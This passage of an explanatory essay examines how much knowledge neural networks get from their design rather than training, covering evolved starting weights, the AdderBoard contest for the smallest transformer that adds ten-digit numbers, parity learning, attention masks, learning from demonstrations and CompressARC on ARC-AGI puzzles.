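Stöckl, Lang and Maass took a related approach with networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. They optimized the probabilities of connections between types of neuron, then drew the individual connections at random. The resulting networks could perform several tasks without training, so the connection probabilities contained enough information to perform these tasks.

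A genome could instead specify which connections exist but not their weights. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), Gaier and Ha searched for such layouts by giving every connection in a network the same weight and testing the network with several values of that weight. Some of the layouts they found could control simple simulated bodies without individually tuned weights, and others recognized handwritten digits far better than chance. The knowledge in these networks is in the layout, so counting the trained weights would not measure it.

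The outer loop can also pass on a learning rule. In 2020, Najarro and Risi evolved rules that change each connection according to the activity of the two units it joins. Their networks began with random weights and received no reward signal during their lifetimes, yet a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk and adapted to leg damage that had not occurred during evolution. But every connection had its own rule with several parameters, so the genome was larger than a list of the weights would have been, and the method did not solve the problem of limited space in the genome.

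In a growth program, the genome contains instructions for building the network step by step. Hamidi and colleagues cite the influence of neural developmental programs, in which a small network controls growth using only information from neighbouring units. Their own modular network grows on a simpler, fixed schedule.

Hamidi and colleagues first trained one module of 20 to 80 units to solve the shortest version of a memory task with over 98% accuracy. They froze its input and internal connections before copying it, so only the final readouts and the connections between modules continued to learn. They used the odd-or-even task and another in which the network must determine whether the latest bit matches an earlier one. They ran the generated and directly trained versions eight times each for every module size.

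A network with 80 units per module and a memory of 40 steps has about 243,000 connections between modules. A g-network of the size they describe can generate these connections from roughly 3,000 parameters, including its learned labels. The generated weights were so regular that two to six basic patterns could reconstruct them to 90% accuracy, compared with more than 20 for directly trained weights. But the small differences between modules must matter, since the group had found earlier that copying these connections didn't work.

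Hamidi and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the length of memory solved by the number of trainable parameters. This measure strongly favours a small generator and doesn't count the computation needed to train it. They also trained everything by gradient descent in one continuous process, without generations or selection. They never used a trained generator to build a new network and compared how quickly it learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the generated wiring would help a new network learn.

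### Selecting networks for what they can learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026) tested this question more directly in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. The genome in their experiments is the full list of starting weights. Each generation trains briefly by gradient descent, and selection favours the networks that perform best after training. The process is Baldwinian because offspring inherit their parent's weights from before training, with a little random noise added. The g-network method is closer to Lamarckian inheritance because its genome learns from weights that training has already improved.

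One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent or ordinary evolution reached the full 1,000. After 2,000 generations, the networks selected for learning lasted 5.3 steps on average, no better than untrained ones, which lasted 6.9. Midler and Vazquez still found signs of what they call latent learning. Given random positions of the pole and cart, these networks pushed in the same direction as successful ones more often than chance. This is weak evidence of skill, because the networks still dropped the pole almost immediately.

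The other task gave more impressive results. A network learned which attributes belong to which items, for example, that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Each generation trained for 100 epochs, and over 4,000 generations the networks' error stayed flat or rose. But when Midler and Vazquez then trained networks from different generations until they were over 99% accurate, networks with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 epochs on average, while those from generation 4,000 needed 148.

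Evolution also changed the order of learning. Networks with ordinary random weights usually learn to separate broad categories before narrow ones, for instance plants from animals before birds from fish. The evolved networks learned to separate categories at all levels at about the same time.

If all 100 networks in each generation trained for 100 epochs, evolving this speed took 40 million epochs of training and saved each later learner about 1,450. Nearly 28,000 learners would have to use the evolved weights before the epochs saved equaled the epochs used. All the networks from generation 4,000 took exactly 148 epochs, which suggests that the repeated tests started from the same evolved weights. If so, the very small p-value that Midler and Vazquez report doesn't show that another evolutionary run would produce the same speed-up.

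The journal eLife published the study with its reviews on 27 August 2026, before any revision. In its assessment, eLife called the work "useful" but the evidence "incomplete", and said it was unclear how much the models differ from earlier ones. Princeton University, where both researchers work, has a patent pending on related technology.

One reviewer objected that a genome containing every weight is biologically implausible. This is a serious problem because real genomes can hold so little information. The reviewer also asked for a comparison with networks that go through repeated brief training and noise without selection, because the published experiments don't isolate what selection contributes.

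The other reviewer thought Midler and Vazquez had rediscovered an existing algorithm, ES-MAML. MAML looks for starting weights that give good results after a few training steps, and ES-MAML uses an evolutionary method for that search. The reviewer correctly pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms already inherited an unlearned starting state, although Midler and Vazquez describe that model as Lamarckian. The reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on the chosen settings. The networks never appear to master the task with 100 epochs per generation, yet the most evolved ones master it in 148 epochs.

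### A better start or faster learning

An evolved network can reach a target sooner because it starts with more skill, because it learns faster, or both. Comparing total training times doesn't distinguish these causes. An experimenter can separate them by shifting the learning curves so that they start at the same performance.

Suppose an evolved network starts at performance a and needs E epochs to reach b. A randomly started network needs T(a) epochs to reach a and T(b) to reach b. The total saving is

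T(b) − E = T(a) + [T(b) − T(a) − E]

T(a) is the saving from the head start, and the part in brackets is the saving from faster learning. If the random network reaches 76% after ten epochs and 89% after 30, an evolved network that starts at 76% and takes 20 epochs to reach 89% benefits only from its better start. If it takes five epochs instead, it saves 25 in total, ten from the head start and 15 from faster learning.

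| Experiment | Better start | Faster learning from equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Shuvaev and colleagues, photographs | yes, 76% before training | no, the shifted curves overlap |
| Barabási and Beynon, digits | yes, up to 93% | not compared |
| Midler and Vazquez, items and attributes | no | yes, about 11 times faster |
| Hamidi and colleagues, memory tasks | not tested | not tested |

Of the groups discussed here, only Shuvaev and colleagues compared shifted learning curves directly. Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks start with about the same error as random networks, or higher, so they have no head start and the whole saving comes from faster learning.

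Even so, two networks with equal performance can start with different amounts of knowledge. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an organism with one open connection and another with ten both score nothing until they guess correctly. By the test above, the first learns faster, because it needs two guesses on average instead of 1,024. Its learning method is no better, but it starts with nine more correct settings, which don't show in its performance. If the right settings changed, those nine would be a handicap.

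Something similar could be true of Midler and Vazquez's networks, because they evolved and learned on the same task. One reviewer suggested evolving networks on a range of tasks and then testing them on a specific one. A speed-up on a task that played no part in selection would be much better evidence that evolution had improved the learning machinery.

Larger starting weights could also explain both the faster learning and the loss of the usual order. Midler and Vazquez started with weights spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.06. Each generation then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even without selection, 4,000 generations of noise would produce a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63, which is about 11 times the original. Very small starting weights tend to make a network learn slowly and in stages, while larger ones can let it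 learn many distinctions at once.

The eLife reviewer who questioned the algorithm's novelty similarly suspected from the results that evolution had merely pushed the network's responses to different items apart, making the problem much easier for gradient descent. Midler and Vazquez could test this by shuffling the evolved weights, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with theirs, or by starting with random weights spread as widely as the evolved ones. If either kind of network also learned in about 150 epochs, evolution would have supplied little more than a better scale for the weights, which a designer can set with a single number.

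## Finding the smallest network that learns addition

The smallest transformer reported to have learned ten-digit addition has 57 parameters. Another, whose weights an AI agent set directly rather than by training, has five. Both were built for a contest that began in early 2026. The parameter counts don't measure how much a system must contain before it can add, because much of what these networks contain is in their design, which the contest doesn't count. The rule for addition is fully known, so one can check which parts of it the designer supplied.

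### The contest and the task

The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos used the same prompt to ask two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for the smallest transformer that could learn to add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. He then opened the challenge to everyone, with a public ranking called AdderBoard.

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. It must write the answer one digit at a time, and each digit becomes part of the input for the next. The program that runs the network may not contain any steps specific to addition. In principle, the same program should work for another task with different weights.

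Write xᵢ and yᵢ for the digits in column i, counting from the units. The answer's digit zᵢ and the carry cᵢ are

zᵢ = (xᵢ + yᵢ + cᵢ₋₁) mod 10

cᵢ = 1 if xᵢ + yᵢ + cᵢ₋₁ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten. A network therefore has to find the two digits that belong in the same column, add them, and pass carries along. In a transformer, attention can do the finding. It gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. A feedforward layer, which works on each position separately, can then do the arithmetic.

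Two random digits have a 45% chance of adding up to ten or more, so a network that ignored carries would get only about one sum in 400 right. But long carries are rare, because an incoming carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to exactly nine, which happens one time in ten. Only about one in 44,000 random pairs of numbers has a carry that passes through five or more columns.

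The rules allow reversed digits, so a network can write the units first and work out each carry from the column it has just finished. If the two digits in that column add up to s and the network wrote o, then s − o is 9 or 10 when there is a carry, and 0 or −1 when there isn't. For 47 + 85, the units add up to 12 and the network writes 2, so the difference is 10 and there is a carry.

### From 6,080 parameters to five

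By April 2026, the top trained network on the board had 62 parameters and got every test sum right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57, though the April board still listed an earlier version with 67.

AdderBoard ranks networks with hand-set weights separately. These networks show only that addition is representable, meaning that some setting of the weights performs it. Addition is learnable in a given design only if a training procedure can also find such a setting from data. The best hand-set entry in April had ten parameters. In October, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* the five-parameter design, which an AI agent built from the contest rules in eight minutes for about a dollar in model costs.

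| Network | How it got its weights | Parameters | Test sums correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first entry | training | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first entry | training | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Best trained entry, April 2026 | training | 62 | 100% |
| MicroAdder | training | 57 | 100% |
| Best hand-set entry, April 2026 | set by hand | 10 | 100% |
| Infinity Machine's entry | set by hand | 5 | 100% |

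Each record is only an upper limit on how many parameters a network needs. Several participants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but later entries succeeded with less than a tenth of that number, so the collapse came from the designs people had tried, not from a basic limit on learning addition.

### How five numbers can add

The five-parameter network gives each number ten digits, units first, followed by a zero, so each number takes up 11 places. A fixed position code repeats every 11 places, which gives matching digits of the two numbers and the answer the same code. The network then writes each digit in four steps:

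1. One attention calculation picks out the current column and averages its two digits.
2. Another picks out the previous column and the digit just written, and computes (s − o)/3. This is at least 3 if a carry is due, and at most 0 if not.
3. A gate with a threshold of 1.5 turns the result into a carry of 1 or 0.
4. The network scores each possible digit k by cos((2π/10) × (x + y + carry − k)) and writes the digit with the highest score.

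The cosine returns to its maximum whenever the quantity in brackets is a multiple of ten, so it does the "mod 10" automatically. In the tens column of 47 + 85, the sum is 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, and 3 gets the highest score.

The five parameters are the angle 2π/10, a factor of 2 that turns the average back into a sum, the threshold, and two large numbers that make the attention and the gate sharp. The network got nothing right when these were random, but anyone who understood the design could choose the right values without seeing an example of addition. Most of the knowledge of addition is in the spacing of 11, the two attention calculations and the cosine, none of which counts as a parameter.

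A design like this may also be hard to train. The gate is so sharp that, for ordinary inputs at the chosen settings, a small change in its input changes its output by less than a billionth of that amount, which leaves gradient descent almost no gradient to use. Zarechnev thinks trained networks need extra parameters partly because their carry thresholds are softer.

He compares his 57 parameters with hand-set designs of 36 to 40, and attributes the difference to gradient descent having to find the solution without being given it in advance. A hand-set network now needs only five parameters, but its design is different and has more of addition built in, so comparing it with his 57 doesn't isolate the effect of learning. A fair test would train the five-parameter design from random weights and see whether it reaches the hand-set solution.

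*181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Liu replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine neighbouring columns directly. The network he designed needed about ten parameters, including weights in the ratio 1:10:100 for successive columns. That ratio was hard to learn and some units could get stuck at zero, so the network he trained had 181 parameters. Its weights still ended up in roughly the planned ratio.

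### MicroAdder taken apart

MicroAdder is a useful worked example because Zarechnev explains what each of its 57 parameters does. It represents every position with five numbers, two for the digit and three for its place. The last column of the table below uses the sizes of the parts to calculate how many numbers each would need if the designer hadn't fixed or shared any.

| Part | Learned numbers | Without fixing or sharing |
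|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 3 | 20 |
| Ten places | 0 | 30 |
| Separators, end mark and final carry place | 6 | 12 |
| Matching of positions in attention | 13 | 24 |
| Output of attention | 10 | 25 |
| First feedforward layer | 10 | 10 |
| One matrix with three uses | 10 | 30 |
| Normalization | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 57 | 166 |

The digits lie on a circle. Digit d has the coordinates

[A cos(start + d × step), A sin(start + d × step)]

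so training has to find only a radius, a starting angle and a step, instead of 20 separate coordinates. The designer has supplied the knowledge that digits come in order and are evenly spaced. With 20 free numbers, the network would have to learn from examples that 7 and 8 are as far apart as 2 and 3.

The trained network placed the ten digits on an arc of only 69°, so it doesn't use the circle as a clock in the way the five-parameter design does. The curve is still necessary for every digit to be a possible answer. The network's answer is the digit whose coordinates have the largest dot product with its final state, and if the ten points lay on a straight line, only 0 or 9 could have a uniquely largest one.

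The position codes are fixed. Place i has the code

[3.5 cos(2πi/10), 3.5 sin(2πi/10), 0.15i]

and both input numbers and the first ten digits of the answer use the same ten codes. The design therefore already shows which digits share a column, which is most of what digit alignment requires. Training only has to find which column to look at for each digit of the answer. Zarechnev connects the period of ten with base ten, but these codes number the places, not the values of the digits. They would suit ten-digit numbers in any base.

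Tied weights are numbers that the network uses for more than one job. One matrix of ten numbers brings digits into the attention layer, turns the final state into an answer, and adds the feedforward layer's corrections to the state. Zarechnev noticed that the corrections in the 67-parameter version already fell almost entirely in the part of the state that determines the answer, and he then built this into the design. This sharing builds in the assumptions that input and output digits are the same kind of thing and that a carry matters only through its effect on the output digit.

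Attention matches one position's query against another's key, and normally computes queries and keys with separate matrices. MicroAdder uses a single matrix for both, plus a rotation by one learned angle. Without the rotation, any two positions would match equally well in both directions, so the network couldn't distinguish the next column from the previous one. This choice draws less on knowledge of addition itself than on knowledge of what a trained adder turns out to need.

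The last major ingredient was the choice of training examples. Since long carries are rare in random sums, Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples rich in carries and then reduced their share to zero on a fixed schedule. An earlier setup used 30% carry-rich examples and a schedule that depended on the network's accuracy, and only about one in ten random starting points, or seeds, led to a working network. That schedule removed the hard examples as accuracy rose, which made accuracy fall and brought them back, so training never settled. With the new examples and schedule, all three seeds he tried with a 74-parameter network succeeded. The choice of examples now supplied the designer's knowledge of which sums are hard.

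Three successes are good evidence of an improvement, but they don't establish the "100%" that Zarechnev reports. A method that worked on half of all seeds would still succeed on three in a row one time in eight. He also changed the network from 75 parameters to 74 between the two sets of runs.

Zarechnev stresses that training starts from random weights, but the design contains a lot that earlier networks had learned. Over nine research sessions, he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, repeatedly trained a network, examined its weights, and fixed or merged any that seemed redundant. A 74-parameter version that learned its position codes ended with a radius of 3.56 and a slope of 0.17, so fixing them at 3.5 and 0.15 in the next version did little harm. This process is more Lamarckian than Baldwinian, because the results of one network's training go directly into the design of the next.

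The search was also hard to plan. Sharing one set of normalization weights failed when the network represented each position with six numbers but worked with five. Several other shortcuts followed the same pattern. Failing to remove something from a network therefore doesn't show that it is necessary.

### What gradient descent learns first

A network whose design allows it to carry doesn't have to learn the units first, as children do. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about ten million parameters to add four numbers of up to three digits each. The networks learned the highest digit of the answer first and then worked down, even when they had to write the units first. Writing the units first made learning slower overall in this experiment.

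The researchers explain the order by how much each input digit, on its own, helps predict the answer. If one of the numbers is in the 900s, the total is more likely to be large, so that number's hundreds digit gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer. But if one of the numbers ends in 9, the last digit of the answer is equally likely to be any digit. As with the odd-ones rule, the network gets no benefit until it combines all four units digits correctly. Once it can predict the carry into the thousands column, the hundreds digits become informative too, and so on down the columns.

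Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Noise from the random answers could have caused the failure, so they also trained networks with correct answers but ignored errors in the thousands digit. The other three digits stayed near chance. This makes the explanation fairly convincing for these networks, although the tiny AdderBoard networks may not learn in the same order.

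The result may help explain why starting with short numbers is useful. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the top digit of the answer is the carry out of the tens column. As the numbers get longer, each column in turn becomes the highest, where the evidence is easiest to use. *A 296-parameter GPT learns to add 10-digit numbers* (Sanyal, 2026) makes the related argument that learning to add short numbers teaches the network the carries it will need for longer ones.

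Sanyal trained one fixed network design either on ten-digit sums alone or on sums of two to ten digits first. Over five seeds, the networks trained on ten-digit sums alone struggled to exceed 97% accuracy, while those also trained on shorter sums passed 99%. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the second group had an additional stage of 100,000 steps with another 10,000 examples, and Sanyal doesn't report giving the first group the same. Both groups received digits already paired by column, so neither had to learn to align them.

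People also choose a rule for carrying, usually without noticing. Dawes and colleagues show that carrying a 1 is only one of many consistent ways to add. In base 3, for example, one could put the digits in the order 0, 2, 1, so that counting goes 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11, and carry a 2. For two-digit numbers in base b there are b^(b−2) equivalent carry rules, or 16 in base 4 and 100 million in base 10. Only four of the base-10 rules always carry the same digit, which can be 1, 3, 7 or 9.

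They trained small recurrent networks, which process one column at a time with the same weights, on every such rule in bases 3 to 5. The training data were all pairs of numbers with up to three digits. Networks trained on a rule that always carried the same digit were nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and still accurate on ten-digit ones. Networks trained on more irregular rules usually did much worse. The more complicated the boundary between different carries in a rule's table, the lower the network's best accuracy (rank correlation −0.87).

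When every digit had an arbitrary label, carrying a one had no advantage over the other rules that carry a single value. The researchers then used base 5 and gave neighbouring digits similar codes, in the usual order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The network learned to carry a one or a four faster than a two or a three. When they arranged the codes in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, it learned to carry a two or a three faster. So any bias towards ordinary carrying came from how they had encoded the digits. MicroAdder's arc gives digits the same kind of order.

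Small architectural choices can matter even when they add hardly any capacity. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) studies addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. Networks often fit all their training examples for this task long before they suddenly start getting new ones right, a pattern researchers call grokking. Singh and colleagues changed only the position of layer normalization, a step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread.

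Normalizing the inputs to the feedforward layer led to the fastest generalization. Normalizing only the values that determine what the network attends to slowed generalization, and that network had still not generalized after 10,000 passes through the data. Singh and colleagues found that an ordinary network uses the overall size of the feedforward layer's inputs as a shortcut for memorizing, which normalization removes. In attention, however, the size of the values lets the network control how widely it spreads its attention, and it has to attend to both numbers to add them.

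The experiments compared six normalization arrangements, including no normalization, so specifying which one was used takes about 2.6 bits. Those bits add very little to any count of built-in knowledge, but the choice had a large effect on how soon the network generalized.

The networks that generalized represented numbers as repeating waves, or angles on a circle, and added them by combining the angles. This is close to what the five-parameter design has built in. Gradient descent can therefore find the same idea by itself, at least in a much larger network and for addition without carries.

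### Comparing the weights with the code

At 32 bits each, MicroAdder's 57 parameters take up 1,824 bits, or 228 bytes. If eight bits each were enough, they would take 456 bits. For comparison, here is a plain Python program for the same job:

```
z=[];c=0
for x,y in zip(a,b):c+=x+y;z+=[c%10];c//=10
z+=[c]
```

The Python program takes two equally long lists of digits, units first, and produces their sum. It has 59 characters, counting line breaks, or 472 bits at eight bits per character, and it works for numbers of any length. Comparing its size with that of the learned weights is rough because Python can already add small numbers. Even so, the weights are not obviously a shorter description of addition than the school method.

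The code around the weights is much longer. At 40 characters a line, 200 lines of model and training code would take 64,000 bits, 35 times as many as the weights, not counting any software libraries the code uses. A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also ranks entries by parameter count but lets each include a file of up to 1 MB, which is eight million bits.

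The weights contain very little information beyond what is in the training code. The training command Zarechnev publishes, including the random seed, is 87 characters long, or 696 bits. Running it recovers all 57 weights in about five minutes, provided the computer reproduces the run exactly. The training code also has to add numbers correctly to produce the examples. The network has no access to that part of the code, so it does learn addition from examples, but a full description of everything that produced the network already contains the rule for addition.

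### When a small count misleads

AdderBoard doesn't count fixed position codes. MicroAdder uses four fixed numbers to generate its codes and six more, all zero, for a separator and the end mark. Including these ten numbers would bring its total to 67. Paradigm's rules count frozen parameters and most stored constants, so a version of MicroAdder that stored its ten position codes as a table of 30 numbers would come to 93. People can also game a parameter counter by rewriting weights as constants in the code, so a fair comparison requires someone to read the code.

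Numerical precision can change which of two networks counts as smaller. One hand-set entry has only 36 parameters, but it builds powers of ten into its attention and needs 64-bit arithmetic. At that precision its parameters would take 2,304 bits, more than the 1,824 bits for MicroAdder's 57 parameters at 32 bits each.

A record may also depend on a lucky seed. The MicroAdder code repository, which Zarechnev publishes under the user name evindor, lists three successful seeds for the 74-parameter network but only one each for the 67- and 57-parameter versions. Choosing one successful seed out of ten adds only about 3.3 bits to the description, but it matters a lot when judging how reliably a design learns. The repository describes the accompanying paper as "not a real scientific paper" and the work as a weekend project, so the 57-parameter result needs independent runs with other seeds.

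A network can score 99% on the test without carrying properly. Suppose it works out each digit from its own column and the three below it. It fails only when a carry starts and then passes through at least three columns, which happens in about 0.3% of random pairs. It would pass the test easily but get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. AdderBoard's verification program also tests ten edge cases, including the longest carries, but ten failures in 10,010 sums would barely change the score. Liu's paper construction, which uses only three columns, has the same weakness. He estimates its accuracy at 99.5%, but this seems to be the figure for a single digit. For whole sums it would be about 96%, below the contest's threshold.

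Longer numbers are a harder test of whether a network has learned a general rule. MicroAdder has codes for only ten places and a final carry, so it cannot take eleven-digit numbers. Dawes and colleagues' recurrent networks can take numbers of any length because they repeat the same step for each column, and some remained accurate on numbers more than three times as long as those they had trained on. In base 5, such a network has about 200 parameters, so it would rank well below MicroAdder in a search for the smallest network, even though it has learned a step that it can keep repeating.

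## Learning logic and rules with little built in

Networks that start from random weights learn single logic gates easily. They learn longer rules reliably only when a designer supplies extra help, such as a helpful input layout, a list of which inputs interact, or a demonstration of every step. Some of these additions take only a few bits to specify, but they determine whether the network learns the rule at all.

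### From AND to parity

A simple unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights and threshold lets it compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The unit has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold t must be above zero. It has to switch on for either input alone, so each weight must be at least t. Then the two weights add up to at least 2t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, where XOR requires it to stay off.

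Three units can compute XOR. One computes OR, another computes AND, and the third subtracts the second's output from the first's. Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs by testing whether an odd number of them are 1, and a small network can still compute it. For 30 inputs, the network can use 30 hidden units, where unit k switches on if at least k inputs are 1. An output unit then adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even.

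Parity may be hard to learn by gradient descent. Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset S of n inputs, written as p(x) = +1 or −1. For squared error, the part of a weight's gradient that depends on the target is, up to a constant, the average of p(x)g(x) over all inputs, where g(x) is how much the network's output changes as the weight increases. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the sum of the squares of these averages over all subsets equals the average of g(x)². For a typical subset, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is therefore only about 1/√(2ⁿ) of the size of g.

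With 30 inputs, that is about one part in 33,000. Estimating the gradient from m random examples adds noise of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal takes around 2³⁰, or a billion, examples. The problem is much milder if the learner only has to consider subsets of two or three inputs, because there are far fewer of them.

The examples contain enough information to identify the rule. Specifying the subset takes 30 bits, and each example gives one linear equation about it in arithmetic modulo 2. About 40 random examples almost always determine the subset, and a program that solves linear equations finds it immediately. But that program has a great deal built in, because it assumes that the rule is a parity.

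### The same adder in one column or two

Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained logic gates and adders in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, each using only its neighbourhood. They replaced the usual hand-written rule with a small neural network. A disc of cells holds each bit, with inputs on the left of the grid and outputs on the right, so signals have to travel through the cells in between.

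Averaged over ten seeds, AND took 49 training steps and XOR took 85. The four gates that a single threshold unit can compute all took under 55 steps, while XOR and its opposite, XNOR, took more than 65. Step counts varied a lot between seeds, so the gap is only suggestive. A half-adder, which adds two bits and outputs a sum and a carry, took 366 steps.

Training a 4-bit adder took 9,976 steps on average when both input numbers were in a single column, and 3,770 when they were side by side in two columns. For 8-bit numbers, all ten two-column runs succeeded, in 5,142 steps on average. None of the ten single-column runs succeeded within 20,000 steps, and one that continued to 50,000 still got fewer than seven of the nine output bits right.

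The single-column 8-bit runs used a larger grid because 16 bits don't fit in one column of the smaller grid. The 4-bit comparison is cleaner because both layouts used the same grid. Zhechev and Walas suggest that the two-column layout helps by placing matching bits next to each other, but they haven't tested this explanation separately.

Input layout is therefore part of what a designer builds in. It gives the network a hint about which bits probably belong together, much as MicroAdder's position codes do. Choosing between two layouts takes only one bit of information, but here one layout succeeded ten times out of ten and the other never did. The description-length bound, which converts bits into examples, does not capture this effect because it assumes that the learner has already found a rule that fits. The 4-bit result is also about how fast training finds a rule, since training soon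 covers all 256 pairs of 4-bit numbers and leaves little to generalize to.

### Telling a transformer which inputs interact

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, studied the choice between rules directly. Their simplest task has 15 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two, which is two-bit parity in another notation. They removed every training example in which the first two inputs were both −1. On the remaining examples, adding the two inputs and subtracting 1 gives the same answer as multiplying them. When both inputs are −1, the product is 1 but the other rule gives −3.

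In all five runs, ordinary transformers fitted all the training data but got every missing case wrong. Nothing in the training data rules out their answers, because the additive rule fits the data as well as the product does. The additive rule is also simpler in that it has no term that multiplies inputs. To get the product instead, the designer has to supply a different inductive bias.

Ma and colleagues did this with a mask, a table M with one entry for each pair of positions. It changes the attention weights to

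softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M))

where QKᵀ/√d measures how well each query matches each key, softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They set the entries for useful pairs to +20, which leaves the attention almost unchanged, and all other entries to −20, which cuts the attention to about two billionths of its usual strength. Training can still adjust the entries.

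| Task | Ordinary transformer, missing cases | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of products of three neighbouring inputs | 4% | 99% |
| Majority of three inputs | 60% | 100% |

Masks with random or zero entries gave no consistent improvement, so the benefit came from the pattern, not the extra parameters. The pattern also had to be strong. For the two-input product, the network still got every missing case wrong with entries of ±5, even though these cut the attention to unwanted pairs by more than 99%. When Ma and colleagues put the same pattern into the starting query and key weights, training soon erased it, so a bias present at the start doesn't necessarily last.

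The masks also reduced the number of examples needed for arithmetic. When trained to add using 4,000 of the million pairs of three-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), transformers with the mask got 60% of new sums right, compared with 1% for ordinary transformers and 2% for the best version with the pattern in its starting weights. For multiplication, with 3% of the pairs used for training, the three scored 78%, 7% and 10%. The masked transformers' addition scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

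However, the mask contains much of the answer. Naming the two relevant inputs out of 15 takes only 6.7 bits, but someone has to know which two they are. For the majority task, the researchers designed the mask to block the wrong rule that transformers would otherwise learn. They acknowledge that this amounts to having an oracle, and that the pattern to use is less clear in areas such as language.

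### Learning a procedure from demonstrations

Demonstrations avoid the parity problem by breaking a long rule into short steps. A learner that sees the running result after each input only has to learn how to combine two bits. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) applies this idea to arithmetic and to running other programs.

The learner works on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. A hand-designed expert follows the schoolbook method on the same grid. Each training trace records what the expert read, wrote and did, but not its internal state, so the learner has to work out what the expert was keeping track of, such as a carry.

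The main version has no nonlinear functions. It keeps a list of numbers h as its internal state, and on reading the symbol x it computes

new h = A[x]h, scores for what to write = B[x]h, scores for where to move = C[x]h

It then writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. Training finds the weight tables A, B and C and the starting value of h.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training input | Longest input in the tests |
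|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Running other programs | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

The best runs were correct up to the longest inputs tested, although success depended on the training schedule. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines requires the learner to take about 50 million correct steps in a row. The program runner has only 4,335 parameters. It trained on traces of five programs and also ran five new ones correctly without changing its weights, because it reads the program from the grid.

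Each of the 250 traces gives the whole working, and someone had to write the expert that produced it, so it would be misleading to say that they do more than the 4,000 sums in the mask experiment. Papazov and colleagues also supplied the unlimited memory, the one-cell view and the set of moves. In the main experiments, they gave the learner's internal state one number for each state the expert has. The program runner can also jump straight to special markers on the grid. The method therefore learns whole procedures from few demonstrations, with less detailed supervision than some earlier systems needed, but a person supplies the procedures.

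The learner's inductive bias still explains part of the result. Papazov and colleagues constructed false procedures for binary addition and multiplication that match every possible trace up to the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. The false adder needs 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the real one. The larger sizes of a second version of the learner had enough room for the false procedures, yet in each of these groups five of six configurations passed the long tests. The smaller size of the real procedures may help, which would fit a preference for simple rules, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

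### Puzzles with a hidden rule

When a system learns addition, the designer already knows the rule and can build in part of it. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles meant to prevent this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "extend the green line until it meets the red one", and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so a designer can supply only general ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

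CompressARC, described in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), uses very little data. For each puzzle, it starts a network of 76,000 parameters from random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. With two guesses per puzzle, it solves 20% of the public evaluation set and 34.75% of the public training set. The work won third place among the papers in the 2025 ARC Prize, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

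The method applies the minimum description length principle. The network turns a random pattern z into all of the puzzle's grids, including the missing one, and training minimizes

bits needed to specify z + bits needed to correct the known grids

CompressARC looks for a short description of the known grids, in the hope that it will also fill in the missing one sensibly. But the formula for the description's length leaves out the network's weights, treating their length as a constant. At 32 bits each, the weights take about 2.4 million bits, while listing a grid of the largest size, 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, takes about 3,000. The description is therefore short only for someone who already has the trained network, so the argument from description length is weaker than it first appears.

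Much of the work is in the architecture, which Liao and Gu themselves call "heavily engineered". They used the public training puzzles to improve it, so information from those puzzles reached the network through its designers. They supplied:

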